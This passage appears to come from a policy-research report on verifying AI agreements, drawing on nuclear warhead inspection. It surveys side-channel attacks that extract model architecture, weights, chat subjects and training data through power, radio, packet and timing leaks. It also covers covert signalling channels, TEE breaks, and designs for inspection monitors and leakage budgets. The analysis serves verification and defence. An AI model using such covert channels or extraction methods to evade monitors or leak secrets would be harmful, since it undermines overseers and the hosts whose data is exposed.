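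Random variation in the counts does not reveal the secret, because the host also uses neutrons to load the detectors. Neutron counts vary from one exposure to the next, and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is equal to the mean. The 900 counts loaded into the first detector therefore vary along with the 300 from the warhead, and the total has a variance of 1,200 at every position. If the host instead loaded exactly 900 counts every time, only the 300 would vary. An inspector who repeated the test often enough would then measure a variance of 300 and learn how many neutrons the dense part lets through.

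A dishonest host could load some detectors to match a fake. To stop this, the host has to prepare a set of detectors for every item, including the reference, and the inspector then decides at random which set goes with which item. Suppose there are $n$ items, and all except the reference are fakes. The host prepares $n-1$ sets to match the fakes and one to match the reference. It escapes if the inspector happens to put that one set behind the reference, which has a probability of $1/n$. Otherwise at least one item has the wrong detectors, and the test misses the mismatch with some probability $\beta$. The host's chance of escaping is therefore at most

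$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With ten items and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19 per cent. A second round with a new random choice would reduce it below 4 per cent.

The detectors are glass tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets of a liquid that is ready to boil, and they contain no electronics. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in place until someone puts the tube under pressure. The host can therefore load a tube with bubbles in private, and both sides can later count the bubbles from photographs. Nobody can hide a switch in a tube of gel, but the inspector still has to check that the tubes respond to neutrons as the host claims. In the proposed procedure, the inspector takes some home to test.

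### The 2016 test

Philippe and colleagues replaced the warhead with five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium cover. They put seven detectors in a row behind the cubes and measured from one direction with neutrons of a single energy. They repeated each test ten times and added up the counts, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles per detector. They then tested an identical pattern of cubes and four altered ones.

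| Change to the pattern | Chance of a result this uneven from an identical item |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Swapped left to right | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube added | Less than 1 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | About 3 in $10^{16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The first three changes were obvious. Detecting the fourth depends on where the two sides set the limit for rejecting a result. If they rejected any result that an honest item would produce less than 5 per cent of the time, they would catch this fake but also reject one honest item in 20. At a limit of 1 per cent, the fake would pass. Using more neutrons would make it easier to distinguish the fake from an honest item.

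The identical pattern gave a flat result within the expected error, as a test that leaks nothing should. However, the experiment was not perfectly zero-knowledge, because the experimenters had to estimate the reference pattern from only ten exposures, and the error in that estimate carried over into the loaded detectors. By their formula, the expected variance at each position was $2N_{\max} + N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\max}$ is the agreed total and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of counts that the reference lets through. The size of the variation therefore depended on the secret. With only seven detectors, nobody could have learned much from it, and a host can shrink the effect by measuring its own warheads more carefully beforehand.

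The paper reports no attempt to reconstruct the hidden pattern from the counts. A trial could add this test with little extra work by drawing the pattern at random from a known list, asking a team to guess it from the final counts, and comparing the team's accuracy with chance.

### A secret foil

A measurement using neutrons of one energy can't always distinguish two materials, so a host might replace plutonium with something that blocks the same number of neutrons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) tests a method that identifies isotopes directly. It uses nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which each isotope absorbs gamma rays in a few very narrow energy ranges and then emits gamma rays of its own.

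In their method, a beam with a wide range of energies passes through the warhead, which removes some of the gamma rays at the energies its isotopes absorb. The rest of the beam hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. The foil absorbs some of the remaining gamma rays and gives off new ones, which the detectors record. Thick lead stops the detectors from seeing the warhead itself. In simplified form, the height of a peak in the recorded spectrum is

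$$\text{height} \propto e^{-aD}\left(1-e^{-bX}\right)$$

where $D$ is the amount of the isotope in the warhead, $X$ is the amount in the foil, and $a$ and $b$ describe how strongly they absorb gamma rays. The inspector sees the height but doesn't know $X$, so can't solve for $D$. A warhead that lets through 40 per cent of the gamma rays, with a foil that responds to 30 per cent of those, gives the same peak as a warhead that lets through 60 per cent with a foil that responds to 20 per cent. As long as the foil stays the same, though, two identical warheads will give the same peak.

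The stand-in warheads were plates of depleted uranium between sheets of plastic. To make fakes, the experimenters replaced some or all of the uranium with lead of almost exactly the same mass per unit area. They measured each object's difference from the genuine one in sigmas, or multiples of the expected random error. One fake with no uranium differed by 7.9 sigmas, and by 9.8 when they measured it again. A thicker fake with no uranium differed by 10.7, and one with half its uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at 3 sigmas would have caught every fake and passed the genuine object, while an alarm set at 5 would have missed the fake that kept half its uranium. All the fakes had the right shape and the wrong material, so the experiment didn't test whether the method would catch the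 right material in the wrong shape.

Each measurement took about an hour. Real warheads are much thicker. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for one uranium design, and about five hours for the hardest plutonium design they considered.

This method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector receives the whole scrambled spectrum rather than a verdict. An isotope usually produces several peaks, and each peak gives another equation that shares some of the same unknowns. With enough peaks and a few approximations, the inspector might be able to work out $D$. The smooth background between the peaks, which contains most of the recorded gamma rays, could also reveal information. It differed by only 2 to 5 per cent between genuine and fake objects measured on the same day, which suggests that it reveals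 little about the material. However, Vavrek and colleagues call a thorough analysis of the background a "vital next step".

They suggest that the host add plates of the same material in front of the warhead, again in secret amounts. Even an inspector who solved all the equations would learn only the combined amount in the warhead and plates. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) proposes a similar filter containing one or two kilograms of plutonium. How well this works depends on what the inspector already knows. Suppose the inspector thinks the warhead is equally likely to contain any amount from 3 to 5 kilograms and then measures a total of 6. If the plates could weigh anything from 1 to 3 kilograms, the inspector has learned nothing. If the inspector knows the plates never weigh more than 2 kilograms, the warhead must contain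 at least 4, and the inspector has gained one bit of information.

### Assumptions behind the protection

Both methods compare an item with a reference, so they fail if the reference is a fake. If the host builds ten identical fakes and the inspector accepts one as the reference, the others will match it. One proposal is for inspectors to arrive without notice at a randomly chosen launch site and take a warhead from a missile on active duty, since a state would be unwise to rely on fakes there. The warhead then has to stay under guard until the test. Vavrek and colleagues describe the choice of an authentic reference as an open question that would require classified knowledge to answer. The British and Norwegian teams had the same problem in 2009, when inspectors could not confirm from their measurements that the object they had followed for several days was ever the declared bomb.

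Protecting the host's secrets also depends on the host presenting the right item, because the detectors give a flat result only when the item matches the counts loaded beforehand. If the host mistakenly tests an empty container, the detector in the first row of the table receives 1,200 counts on top of its preloaded 900, for a total of 2,100. An inspector who realises that the container was empty can subtract 1,200 to find the 900, and then knows that the dense part of a real warhead lets through 300. Testing a fake reveals information in the same way, because each total is off by the difference between the fake and the genuine item at that position. An inspector who can guess what the fake is made of can then work out the genuine design.

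Philippe and colleagues see this as a possible deterrent, since a host that cheats puts its own secrets at risk. But an honest host that is careless runs the same risk. Its staff might bring out the wrong set of detectors, or misalign a warhead slightly on its stand, so that the edges of its parts show up as bumps in the totals. Two warheads of the same type may also differ a little, as Macdonald and Kemp assumed in their work on measuring privacy. The definition of zero-knowledge doesn't cover any of these cases, because it applies only when the statement being proved is true. A trial that uses only genuine, correctly prepared items would therefore miss the conditions in which this method leaks most.

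Repeated measurements make small errors more revealing. Philippe and colleagues report that their method of loading the detectors introduced an error of less than 2 per cent, which on 900 counts could be as much as 18. The random variation in a total of 1,200 is about 35, enough to hide that error in a single inspection. Over 100 inspections, the random variation in the average falls to 3.5, and a constant error of 18 would stand out. An inspector who understood its cause could begin to estimate the original 900. Secret plates have a related weakness. If the host uses different plates in different years, each total sets a new upper limit on what the warhead contains, and the inspector can keep the lowest.

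The host also has to watch the inspector. Philippe and colleagues assume that inspectors work in full view and learn nothing from the detectors except the number of bubbles. Inspectors must not measure how radioactive the detectors have become, presumably because radioactivity fades over time, so measuring it would let them separate the earlier exposure from the later one and recover the picture.

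### What carries over to AI

Comparing digital files is much easier than comparing warheads. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. Identical files always have the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. An inspector who compares the hashes of two sets of model weights learns whether they are identical, with no noise or alignment errors and essentially no false alarms. If the files differ, the hashes don't show where or by how much, so a careless host reveals far less than it would with the bubble detectors.

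An inspector who suspects that a host is using a certain public data set or a copied model can still check by hashing that file and comparing the result with the host's hash. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it. Like the foil, the number must stay secret and be the same for both files in a comparison.

Exact comparison also shows only whether two files are identical. One more training step changes the hash completely, even though the model behaves almost exactly as before. And an agreement is more likely to require that a training run stayed below a limit than that two files match. To check such a limit, the parties need a device or program that processes the secret records, which brings back the problem of double trust. Secure evaluation environments, in which outsiders test a model without seeing its weights, have the same problem.

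Old processors are of limited use. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, millions of times as many as the 6502, so nobody could examine each one. Even if a 6502 could read a million bytes a second, it would need 23 days to read a two-terabyte model once. But it could control the last step, in which a verdict leaves the secure area. The host would then know that only the agreed bits got out, though the inspector would still have to trust the larger machine that produced them.

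Random choice carries over more directly. A host could give the inspector a hash of every job record from a given month before learning which jobs the inspector will examine closely. The host can't alter a record afterwards without changing its hash, just as a host in a warhead inspection can't reload a detector after the inspector has assigned it to a warhead. Close examination would still expose the chosen records unless the host proved facts about them in zero knowledge.

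The analogy is weakest on which objects the inspector should compare. An inspector has some reason to believe that the warhead on an active-duty missile is real, but an AI facility has no equivalent object. The nearest equivalent is a model already serving customers, which gives no information about other models the host may be running. A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but the host could store the declared file on one machine and run a different file on another. If the host calculates the hashes itself, it could also report an old value without opening the file.

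Warheads and their plutonium are hard to duplicate, so an inspector who has watched a state dismantle a warhead knows that the state has one fewer. But a host can delete a set of model weights in front of an inspector and keep a perfect copy in another building. The host also has more to lose from copying, because a rival that copies the weights has the finished model, while a rival that learns the shape of a warhead still has to find the plutonium and build the weapon.

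## Experiments on what AI hardware and model outputs give away

Even if a host never sends its model weights out of the building, its chips draw power, heat up and emit radio waves while using them. Security researchers have measured how much these side channels reveal, and what outsiders can learn from a model's answers and network traffic. Most of their experiments assume an attacker with more freedom than an escorted inspector has, but in a few the attacker only needs to walk a short way down a corridor.

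### Architecture and type of work

The GPUs in most AI data centres report their power draw and temperature to any program that requests them. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested in *Energon* whether these readings reveal which model is running. They ran publicly available transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) on an NVIDIA A40 data-centre GPU and took about seven readings a second for two minutes. Power draw rose in steps as the models generated text, in a pattern that depended on the size of the model. A classifier trained on such readings identified a language model's family correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its number of layers and attention heads (units that relate the words in a text to each other) with 100 per cent accuracy. When other programs shared the GPU, it still identified the family more than 89 per cent of the time.

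An inspector could easily have this access, because power and temperature logs are an obvious way to check how hard the chips worked. But the experiment's conditions were easier for an attacker than those in a busy data centre. The GPU cooled to 28°C before each run, and the classifier had been trained on examples of every model it had to recognise. Identifying one of nine known designs also reveals at most 3.2 bits, while a full description of a model's architecture and training might take 100,000. When the researchers reported the problem, NVIDIA replied that operators should turn these readings off in security-sensitive settings. Doing so in an inspection would also remove some of the inspector's evidence.

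The links between GPUs leak information in a similar way. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used two machines with eight older NVIDIA GPUs each. A spy program with ordinary user rights measured traffic on the shared links and identified which of 18 applications was running on another GPU with 97.8 per cent accuracy. On Google's cloud, some information also leaked between virtual machines, the separate compartments that customers rent on one server. NVIDIA has released a driver update that can block access to the traffic counters, but a cloud customer can install an older driver to restore it. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey, describes a related attack that infers a GPU's workload from congestion on its connection to the rest of the computer.

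An inspection program running on the host's servers could do this, though an inspector on a tour could not. Zhang and colleagues also made two cooperating programs signal to each other through the links at about 70,600 bits a second, with errors in under 5 per cent of the data. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take more than seven years to send, but the 100,000-bit description of its architecture would take 1.4 seconds. A host that lets an inspector's program read secret records therefore has to check how the program behaves as well as what it reports.

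*Peering Inside the Black Box*, by Xiao, Feng and colleagues, presents ModelSpy, a system that reconstructs a model's architecture from the radio waves its GPU gives off, without running any program on the machine. According to Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026), it works from up to six metres away, even through walls, with an antenna small enough to hide in a bag. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* puts its accuracy on the layer structure at up to 97.6 per cent. These are best-case figures, and a row of servers running different jobs would be harder to read than one machine. Still, an inspector carrying a hidden antenna along an approved route could pick up information through a wall the host had built to protect it. Searches like those in the Norwegian exercise would probably prevent this.

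Researchers at NC State recovered a model's layer details from a TPU, Google's AI chip, by placing a probe on top of it. They needed access to the chip while it ran and a second chip of the same type for comparison. An escorted inspector would not get that close unless the agreement allowed permanent sensors inside the servers. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher quoted in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, says anyone who runs a model on a server without physical protection has to assume others can extract its architecture. An inspection lets an outsider past some of that protection.

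### Weights

Weights are much harder to steal this way. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, placed a probe on the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. They recovered all 288 weights (2,304 bits, at 8 bits each) in the first layer of a two-layer network. On average they needed a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer, while an earlier attack on similar hardware had needed millions. They chose the network's inputs, setting most of them to zero so that each recording depended on only one unknown weight.

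Horvath and colleagues then placed an antenna one metre from a much faster GPU, an RTX 4090, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and wanted the eighth, which could have any of 5,106 values. After two million recordings, they ranked all the candidates for one weight in each of three parts of the model. The true values ranked first, fifth and twelfth. An inspector can stand a metre from a server, but could hardly arrange two million recordings with known inputs. The researchers say that the attack has little practical use so far. They expect metal shielding to stop leakage at this distance, though they didn't test it.

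In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) examined how far such attacks are from copying a whole model. They simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements to find the limits of the method itself. They counted an attack as successful if the copied model was as accurate as the original, even if some weights were wrong.

| Target | Layers | Noise-free recordings needed |
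|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 (as modelled) | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

For this attack, a network's depth matters more than its size. An attacker needs inputs that make each layer behave in many different ways, but a neural network discards variation as it processes an input, so deeper layers give the attacker less to compare. In VGG-11, the number of recordings needed roughly doubled with each layer. If that continued to the 96 layers of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the attacker would need about $10^{31}$ recordings. Language models have a different structure from these image classifiers, so this figure is only a rough indication of how far the attack is from working on them.

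Realistic noise widens the gap. When Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulation to the noise in earlier physical measurements, an attack using 12 million recordings recovered exactly only 34 per cent of a trained network's first-layer weights and under 2 per cent of those in the second layer. The results would have looked far better if the attacker had known every preceding weight, as the earlier experiments assumed. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes another recent attack, which recovers a single weight from power measurements, whereas a frontier model may have a trillion weights.

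A partial leak can still be useful to an attacker. The simulated attacker could keep the early layers it had recovered and retrain the rest with much less data than a new model would need. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, so a thief who has the public model needs to steal only those weights.

An inspector who can query a model could extract sensitive information without using an antenna. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted embedding layers, which turn word fragments into numbers, from OpenAI's models using only their public query interface. Methods that recover every weight from queries also exist, but Qaiss and colleagues say these work on small, simple networks that calculate with unusually high precision. The more practical threat is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper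 model to imitate them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), lists distillation among the threats that data centres need to detect. It could transfer a useful part of a model's abilities without revealing any weights, so a trial that only checked whether weights had leaked would miss it.

### Users' chats and training data

Encryption hides what a user and a chatbot write to each other, but not the size or timing of the messages. Most chatbots send each word fragment as soon as they generate it, which produces a long and distinctive sequence of packets. *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether this sequence reveals the subject of a conversation.

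They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with about 11,700 questions on other subjects. A classifier then tried to pick out the money-laundering chats from the packets alone. It scored above 98 per cent for 17 of the models, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

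An inspector who monitors the connections between a data centre and the internet could observe every user's encrypted traffic at once, even if the monitoring equipment couldn't decrypt it. McDonald and Bar Or project that if only one chat in 10,000 were about the target subject, an eavesdropper with this access would find between 5 and 20 per cent of the target chats for 17 models, with no false alarms.

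That projection is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. Their figures imply that each test contained only about 2,300 ordinary chats, so a single false alarm would mean more than four false alarms for every target chat in real traffic. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of alarms that are correct drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the attack tries to find half of the target chats, and one false alarm is enough to cause that drop. Even finding no false alarms in 2,300 chats can't rule out a true rate of 1 in 800, at which nearly all the alarms would be wrong. The experiment proves that the packets leak the subject, but not that anyone could reliably pick out one user in 10,000.

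McDonald and Bar Or also measured three defences, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which stayed unusually vulnerable.

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to hide the length of each fragment | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five fragments at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Other models benefited more. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, adding fake packets lowered the score of a classifier that used only packet sizes from 90 to 72 per cent, but required two to three times as much traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted random padding, and McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining leak is probably too small to exploit with current methods. They also found that the attack improved with more training data, so an intelligence service that collected traffic for a year might do better.

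Some attacks exploit response times instead. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work on services that save time by reusing calculations from previous questions. An answer arrives faster if someone has recently asked a similar question on the same server. An inspector with permission to question a live model could use this to test guesses about what its customers ask.

Training data can also leak through the model's answers. In **membership inference**, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular document was in the training data, often by checking whether the model predicts its text with unusually high confidence. Models also memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word, especially passages that appeared many times in the training data. Inspectors who test a model's abilities have enough access to try membership inference and to try extracting memorised passages. *Power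 Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) extends membership inference to power measurements on small devices, where the attacker may not need the model's answers. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it can be difficult to prove that a model has not memorised or leaked sensitive information, so a host can't promise in advance that a set of test questions is safe.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

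Many proposals for AI inspections would process the host's secrets inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent AI servers. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the machine's operating system never receives, and it also encrypts the links between chips. In a process called attestation, the processor and the GPU issue reports on which software is running, so that someone far away can check it before sending secrets. The TEE protects the model's weights, users' questions and the model's answers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites a fairly small slowdown of 4 to 8 per cent on NVIDIA's H100, though researchers have tested few very large models.

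In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access can break this protection. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, lists three of the attacks. In TEE.fail, the attacker places a device on the connection between a processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. Battering RAM uses a similar, low-cost device to make two memory addresses lead to the same place, so that software can reach data it shouldn't. BadRAM uses the same address trick. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites a fourth attack, WireTap, which broke the server version of Intel's SGX through the memory connection.

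An inspector on an escorted tour has no chance to open a server and attach a device to its memory, but the host owns the building and can do so at any time. For a TEE on the host's premises, these attacks therefore threaten soundness more than they threaten the host's secrets. If a host could extract the key that signs attestation reports, it could claim to be running the agreed inspection software while running something else. It could also read the inspector's confidential test questions. The host's secrets are at risk when the machine is elsewhere, such as at a neutral site, or when the inspector takes it away afterwards to check for tampering. Both sides would then have to keep watch over hardware they had trusted because neither could open it.

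Some leaks don't require anyone to break the encryption. Language models read memory in a regular order as they generate text, and *When Agents Handle Secrets* says that another program on the same machine may be able to observe this even when the model runs in a TEE. Nobody has studied these patterns systematically. Guo and Tomlinson say that a GPU may still hold one user's data when the next user's job begins, so a host would need to clear a GPU's memory before lending it to inspectors for tests. They also say that AI data centres lack established security standards, so inspectors and hosts have no accepted list of precautions to adopt.

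### How an experiment becomes a measurement

Attack papers usually report a success rate, but the parties to an inspection need to know whether a signal leaks sensitive information, how much it leaks, and how far to trust those findings.

The most common way to detect a leak is a statistical test called Test Vector Leakage Assessment, which Horvath and colleagues used on both of their devices. The tester records the hardware many times with one fixed secret value and many times with random values, then compares the average signals at each instant:

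$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{fixed}} - \bar{x}_{\text{random}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s^2_{\text{fixed}}}{n_{\text{fixed}}} + \dfrac{s^2_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{random}}}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average signal in each group, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of recordings. By convention, testers treat a value of $t$ above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. Chance alone produces such a value at about seven instants in a million, so a long recording may contain a few false alarms. Careful testers therefore repeat the experiment and check that any alarm recurs at the same instant.

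Passing this test means little unless the tester also states the number of recordings. Suppose the secret shifts the average signal by a hundredth of its random variation. With 100,000 recordings in each group, $t$ would be around 2.2, and the device would probably pass. With 400,000, $t$ would reach about 4.5. The value of $t$ also doesn't show how much an attacker would learn, because $t$ grows with the number of recordings even though the leak stays the same size.

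A classifier gives a better idea of how much information leaks. If every secret is equally likely, its accuracy on new recordings is a lower bound on an inspector's chance of guessing correctly. Zhang and colleagues' spy program raised the chance of identifying one of 18 applications from 5.6 to 97.8 per cent, or about 4.1 of a possible 4.2 bits of min-entropy leakage. Testers can also estimate mutual information by counting how often each secret and reading occur together, but small samples make this estimate too high. With eight possible secrets, 16 possible readings and 500 recordings, the estimate would be roughly 0.15 bits even if nothing leaked. Testers can check for this error by shuffling the labels, so that the readings no longer match the secrets, and seeing how much leakage the calculation still shows.

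Testers can measure how much a model or a log reveals by planting secrets in it themselves. Suppose they invent a million possible access codes, choose one at random and put it in a model's training data. After training, they rank all the codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the planted code ranks third, the model's outputs have narrowed a million possibilities to three, a gain of 18.3 bits. Even a model that had memorised nothing would score 1.4 bits on average by luck, so testers need to plant several codes to rule out chance.

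**Privacy auditing** uses planted records to test a claim of differential privacy, in which a smaller ε means stronger protection. For each invented record, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include it in the protected data. An attacker then looks at the output and guesses which records are there, with permission to skip any that seem uncertain. If the claimed ε is true, each guess has a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of being right, the same formula as for randomised response. An attacker who is right a fraction $a$ of the time therefore implies

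$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose the auditor plants 1,000 records and the attacker guesses on 63 of them, getting 60 right. That 95 per cent accuracy gives ε ≥ 3.0. Some of that could be luck, but the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the true accuracy is above 88 per cent, which gives ε ≥ 2.0. If the host's device came with a guarantee of ε = 0.1, the guarantee is almost certainly false, perhaps because of a programming error or a side channel that the proof left out.

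If the attacker had guessed right only half the time, the formula would give ε ≥ 0, which is true of every device. A successful attack proves that information leaks to someone with the same access, but an attack may fail only because the attacker wasn't good enough. Horvath and colleagues reduced the recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand, largely by using a better model of how GPUs use energy. A host that had relied on the earlier figures would have overestimated its safety, even though its equipment hadn't changed. Attacks in a trial can therefore only set a minimum for the leakage. A maximum has to come from a proof, such as one based on a limit on the number of possible outputs, and these proofs don't cover radio waves.

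### From one chip to a hall of thousands

The experiments described here used one chip or, at most, one machine with eight chips. No one appears to have published similar measurements for a hall with thousands of chips, so estimates of the effect of scale have to rely on arithmetic and a few clues.

The steps of a training run show up more clearly in a whole hall's power use than in one chip's. Suppose 10,000 chips train one model together. Each draws 100 watts more while calculating than while exchanging results with the others. This signal is twice the random noise in the chip's power, which is about 50 watts. Because the chips switch between the two phases together, their signals add up to a million watts across the hall. Their noise partly cancels and reaches only about 5,000 watts ($50 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}$), so the signal is 200 times the noise. Anyone who can read the hall's power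 meter often enough would see each step of the training run, when it paused and when it ended.

Suppose that one secret weight changes a single chip's power draw by a hundredth of a watt. The signal is the same size at the chip and at the hall's meter, but the noise grows from 50 watts to 5,000. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of the noise, so an attacker using the hall's meter would need 10,000 times as many as one measuring the chip alone.

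Parallel processing can hide weights even within one chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) notes that counting a network's layers is harder on parallel hardware, and *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes an attack that became more complicated when the chip processed just two channels at once. But Horvath and colleagues used parallelism to help their attack. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and the threads they targeted used the same weight at the same moment, so adding up the expected energy for the whole group made the weight easier to find.

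In principle, an attacker could do the same with thousands of chips that hold copies of the same weights, but the signals would have to line up to within a fraction of a billionth of a second, the time an RTX 4090 takes for one clock cycle. Horvath and colleagues had to correct for small timing shifts even with one GPU, and a building's power meter is far too slow to record such differences. Weights are therefore probably safer in a large hall than in a laboratory, as long as the inspector measures the hall as a whole. They are much less protected from a sensor beside a single chip, because that chip's signal is much stronger there than its neighbours'.

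The type of work a hall runs is probably harder to keep secret. Hundreds of unrelated jobs would blur together in the hall's power readings, but a single large training run would leave a clear pattern. Agreements that limit large training runs would send inspectors to halls devoted to such runs. The power meter would show them how long a run took, which they need to know, but also how often it failed and restarted, which the host may not have agreed to reveal.

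## Designs and pilots for inspecting AI facilities

Most designs for AI inspections keep detailed readings and logs away from the inspector. Equipment at the host's site records what the chips do, and a sealed system checks the records and releases only a result. The designs differ in where the check takes place and how much people have to see for the check to work.

### Network taps and a sealed evaluation room

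*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for two rival states that don't trust each other's electronics. The paper is a working draft, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

The design starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world, including users' questions and the model's answers. Each tap turns slices of the traffic into hashes and sends out only the hashes, while the host keeps the traffic. The inspector's list of hashes doesn't show what the traffic contained, or even what type of file it was.

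The host calculates the same hashes to make sure the tap sends nothing else. But the inspector could have built the tap to hide a message in the exact timing or colour of its light pulses. The host's equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. A glass splitter returns a copy to the tap, which checks that the host hasn't changed the hashes.

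The number of hashes could still reveal how busy the servers are. Cankaya leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover. If a tap produces one hash for every fixed amount of data, the inspector could count them and notice a quiet weekend or a sudden surge. Producing one hash per second would avoid this. The host can also publish labels for the hashes, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", to help the inspector choose which ones to check, but a full set of labels would show what kinds of work the facility did and when.

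The inspector then picks hashes at random and asks the host to feed the matching traffic, the model's weights and the settings of the original calculation into an evaluation environment inside the host's own building. The environment has at least three small, isolated computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against its hash, runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and looks for forbidden uses. A result leaves the environment only if all the clusters agree on it. If they find no problem, the inspector may receive only the list of hashes that passed. Otherwise, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious records.

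Random checks keep the workload small. If 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many chips the host has. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, which helps to catch cheating. But each new program tests something new about the host's past work, so the host has to examine what the program's output would reveal before approving it.

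### Faults, false alarms and leakage

The inspector could send a signal by programming its cluster to fail. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as a one-bit leak and proposes an agreed limit on faults, with an investigation if the equipment exceeds it.

Counting one bit per fault underestimates the leakage if the inspector can see which check failed. With 3,000 checks a day, any of the 3,000 could fail, so a single fault can convey about 11.6 bits. A limit of ten faults a year would allow about 179 bits, enough for a 22-character phrase. If the host released one combined result a day instead, the same limit would allow only about 63 bits. Cankaya leaves open how large a leakage budget would be acceptable.

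False alarms could expose much more. AI programs would judge whether the records show a forbidden use, and readers of the draft objected that these programs would often be wrong. With 3,000 checks a day, if the programs wrongly flagged one record in 1,000, the inspector would receive about 1,100 false alarms a year. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure after an alarm but doesn't specify the levels, so nobody can yet estimate how much an honest host would reveal to show that an alarm was false.

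Different parts of the system also need different levels of protection. At the main servers, the host might secretly send out useful work without passing it through the taps. This takes a fair amount of data, so Cankaya aims to keep hidden signals below thousands of bits a second rather than eliminate them. In the evaluation environment, the inspector's own machines handle weights and customers' data, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The environment might fill only three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data hall.

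### A neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing the checks in a second data centre. The host's data centre again produces hashes of its work. The host then sends encrypted records to the second centre, which both sides have built, inspected and guarded, preferably in a third country. Computers there run the inspector's tests on the host's records without showing either side the other's data. Both sides receive the hashes and the test results, and the centre deletes everything else.

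In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the host's building, even in encrypted form. With a neutral centre, data does leave the building, and a breach could expose secrets from several facilities at once, but the inspector has less reason to fear that the host has tampered with the machines or read the confidential test questions. Harack and colleagues suggest giving either side the right to wipe or destroy the centre's memory in an emergency, but they say there is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems. One version of the centre relies on trusted execution environments, which researchers have broken by attaching devices to the hardware, so it would need guards as well as encryption.

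If software can't settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine the secret material as a last resort. The assessors would live apart from most of society for a time to keep them from passing on what they saw. They could spend the later part of that period on less sensitive material, while the earlier secrets lost their value. Isolation might protect a training method that competitors will discover within months, but not a military secret that matters for decades.

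### Inspections with more physical access

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* says that inspectors could begin almost immediately by counting chips, examining them for tampering, auditing a site's security and installing cameras.

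Each of these tasks reveals more than the agreement covers. A security audit reveals where the host's defences are weak, and permanent cameras can show who repairs which machines and when new equipment arrives. Counting chips requires walking through the halls, and in Field Test 34, plant tours exposed most of the secrets at the lowest access level.

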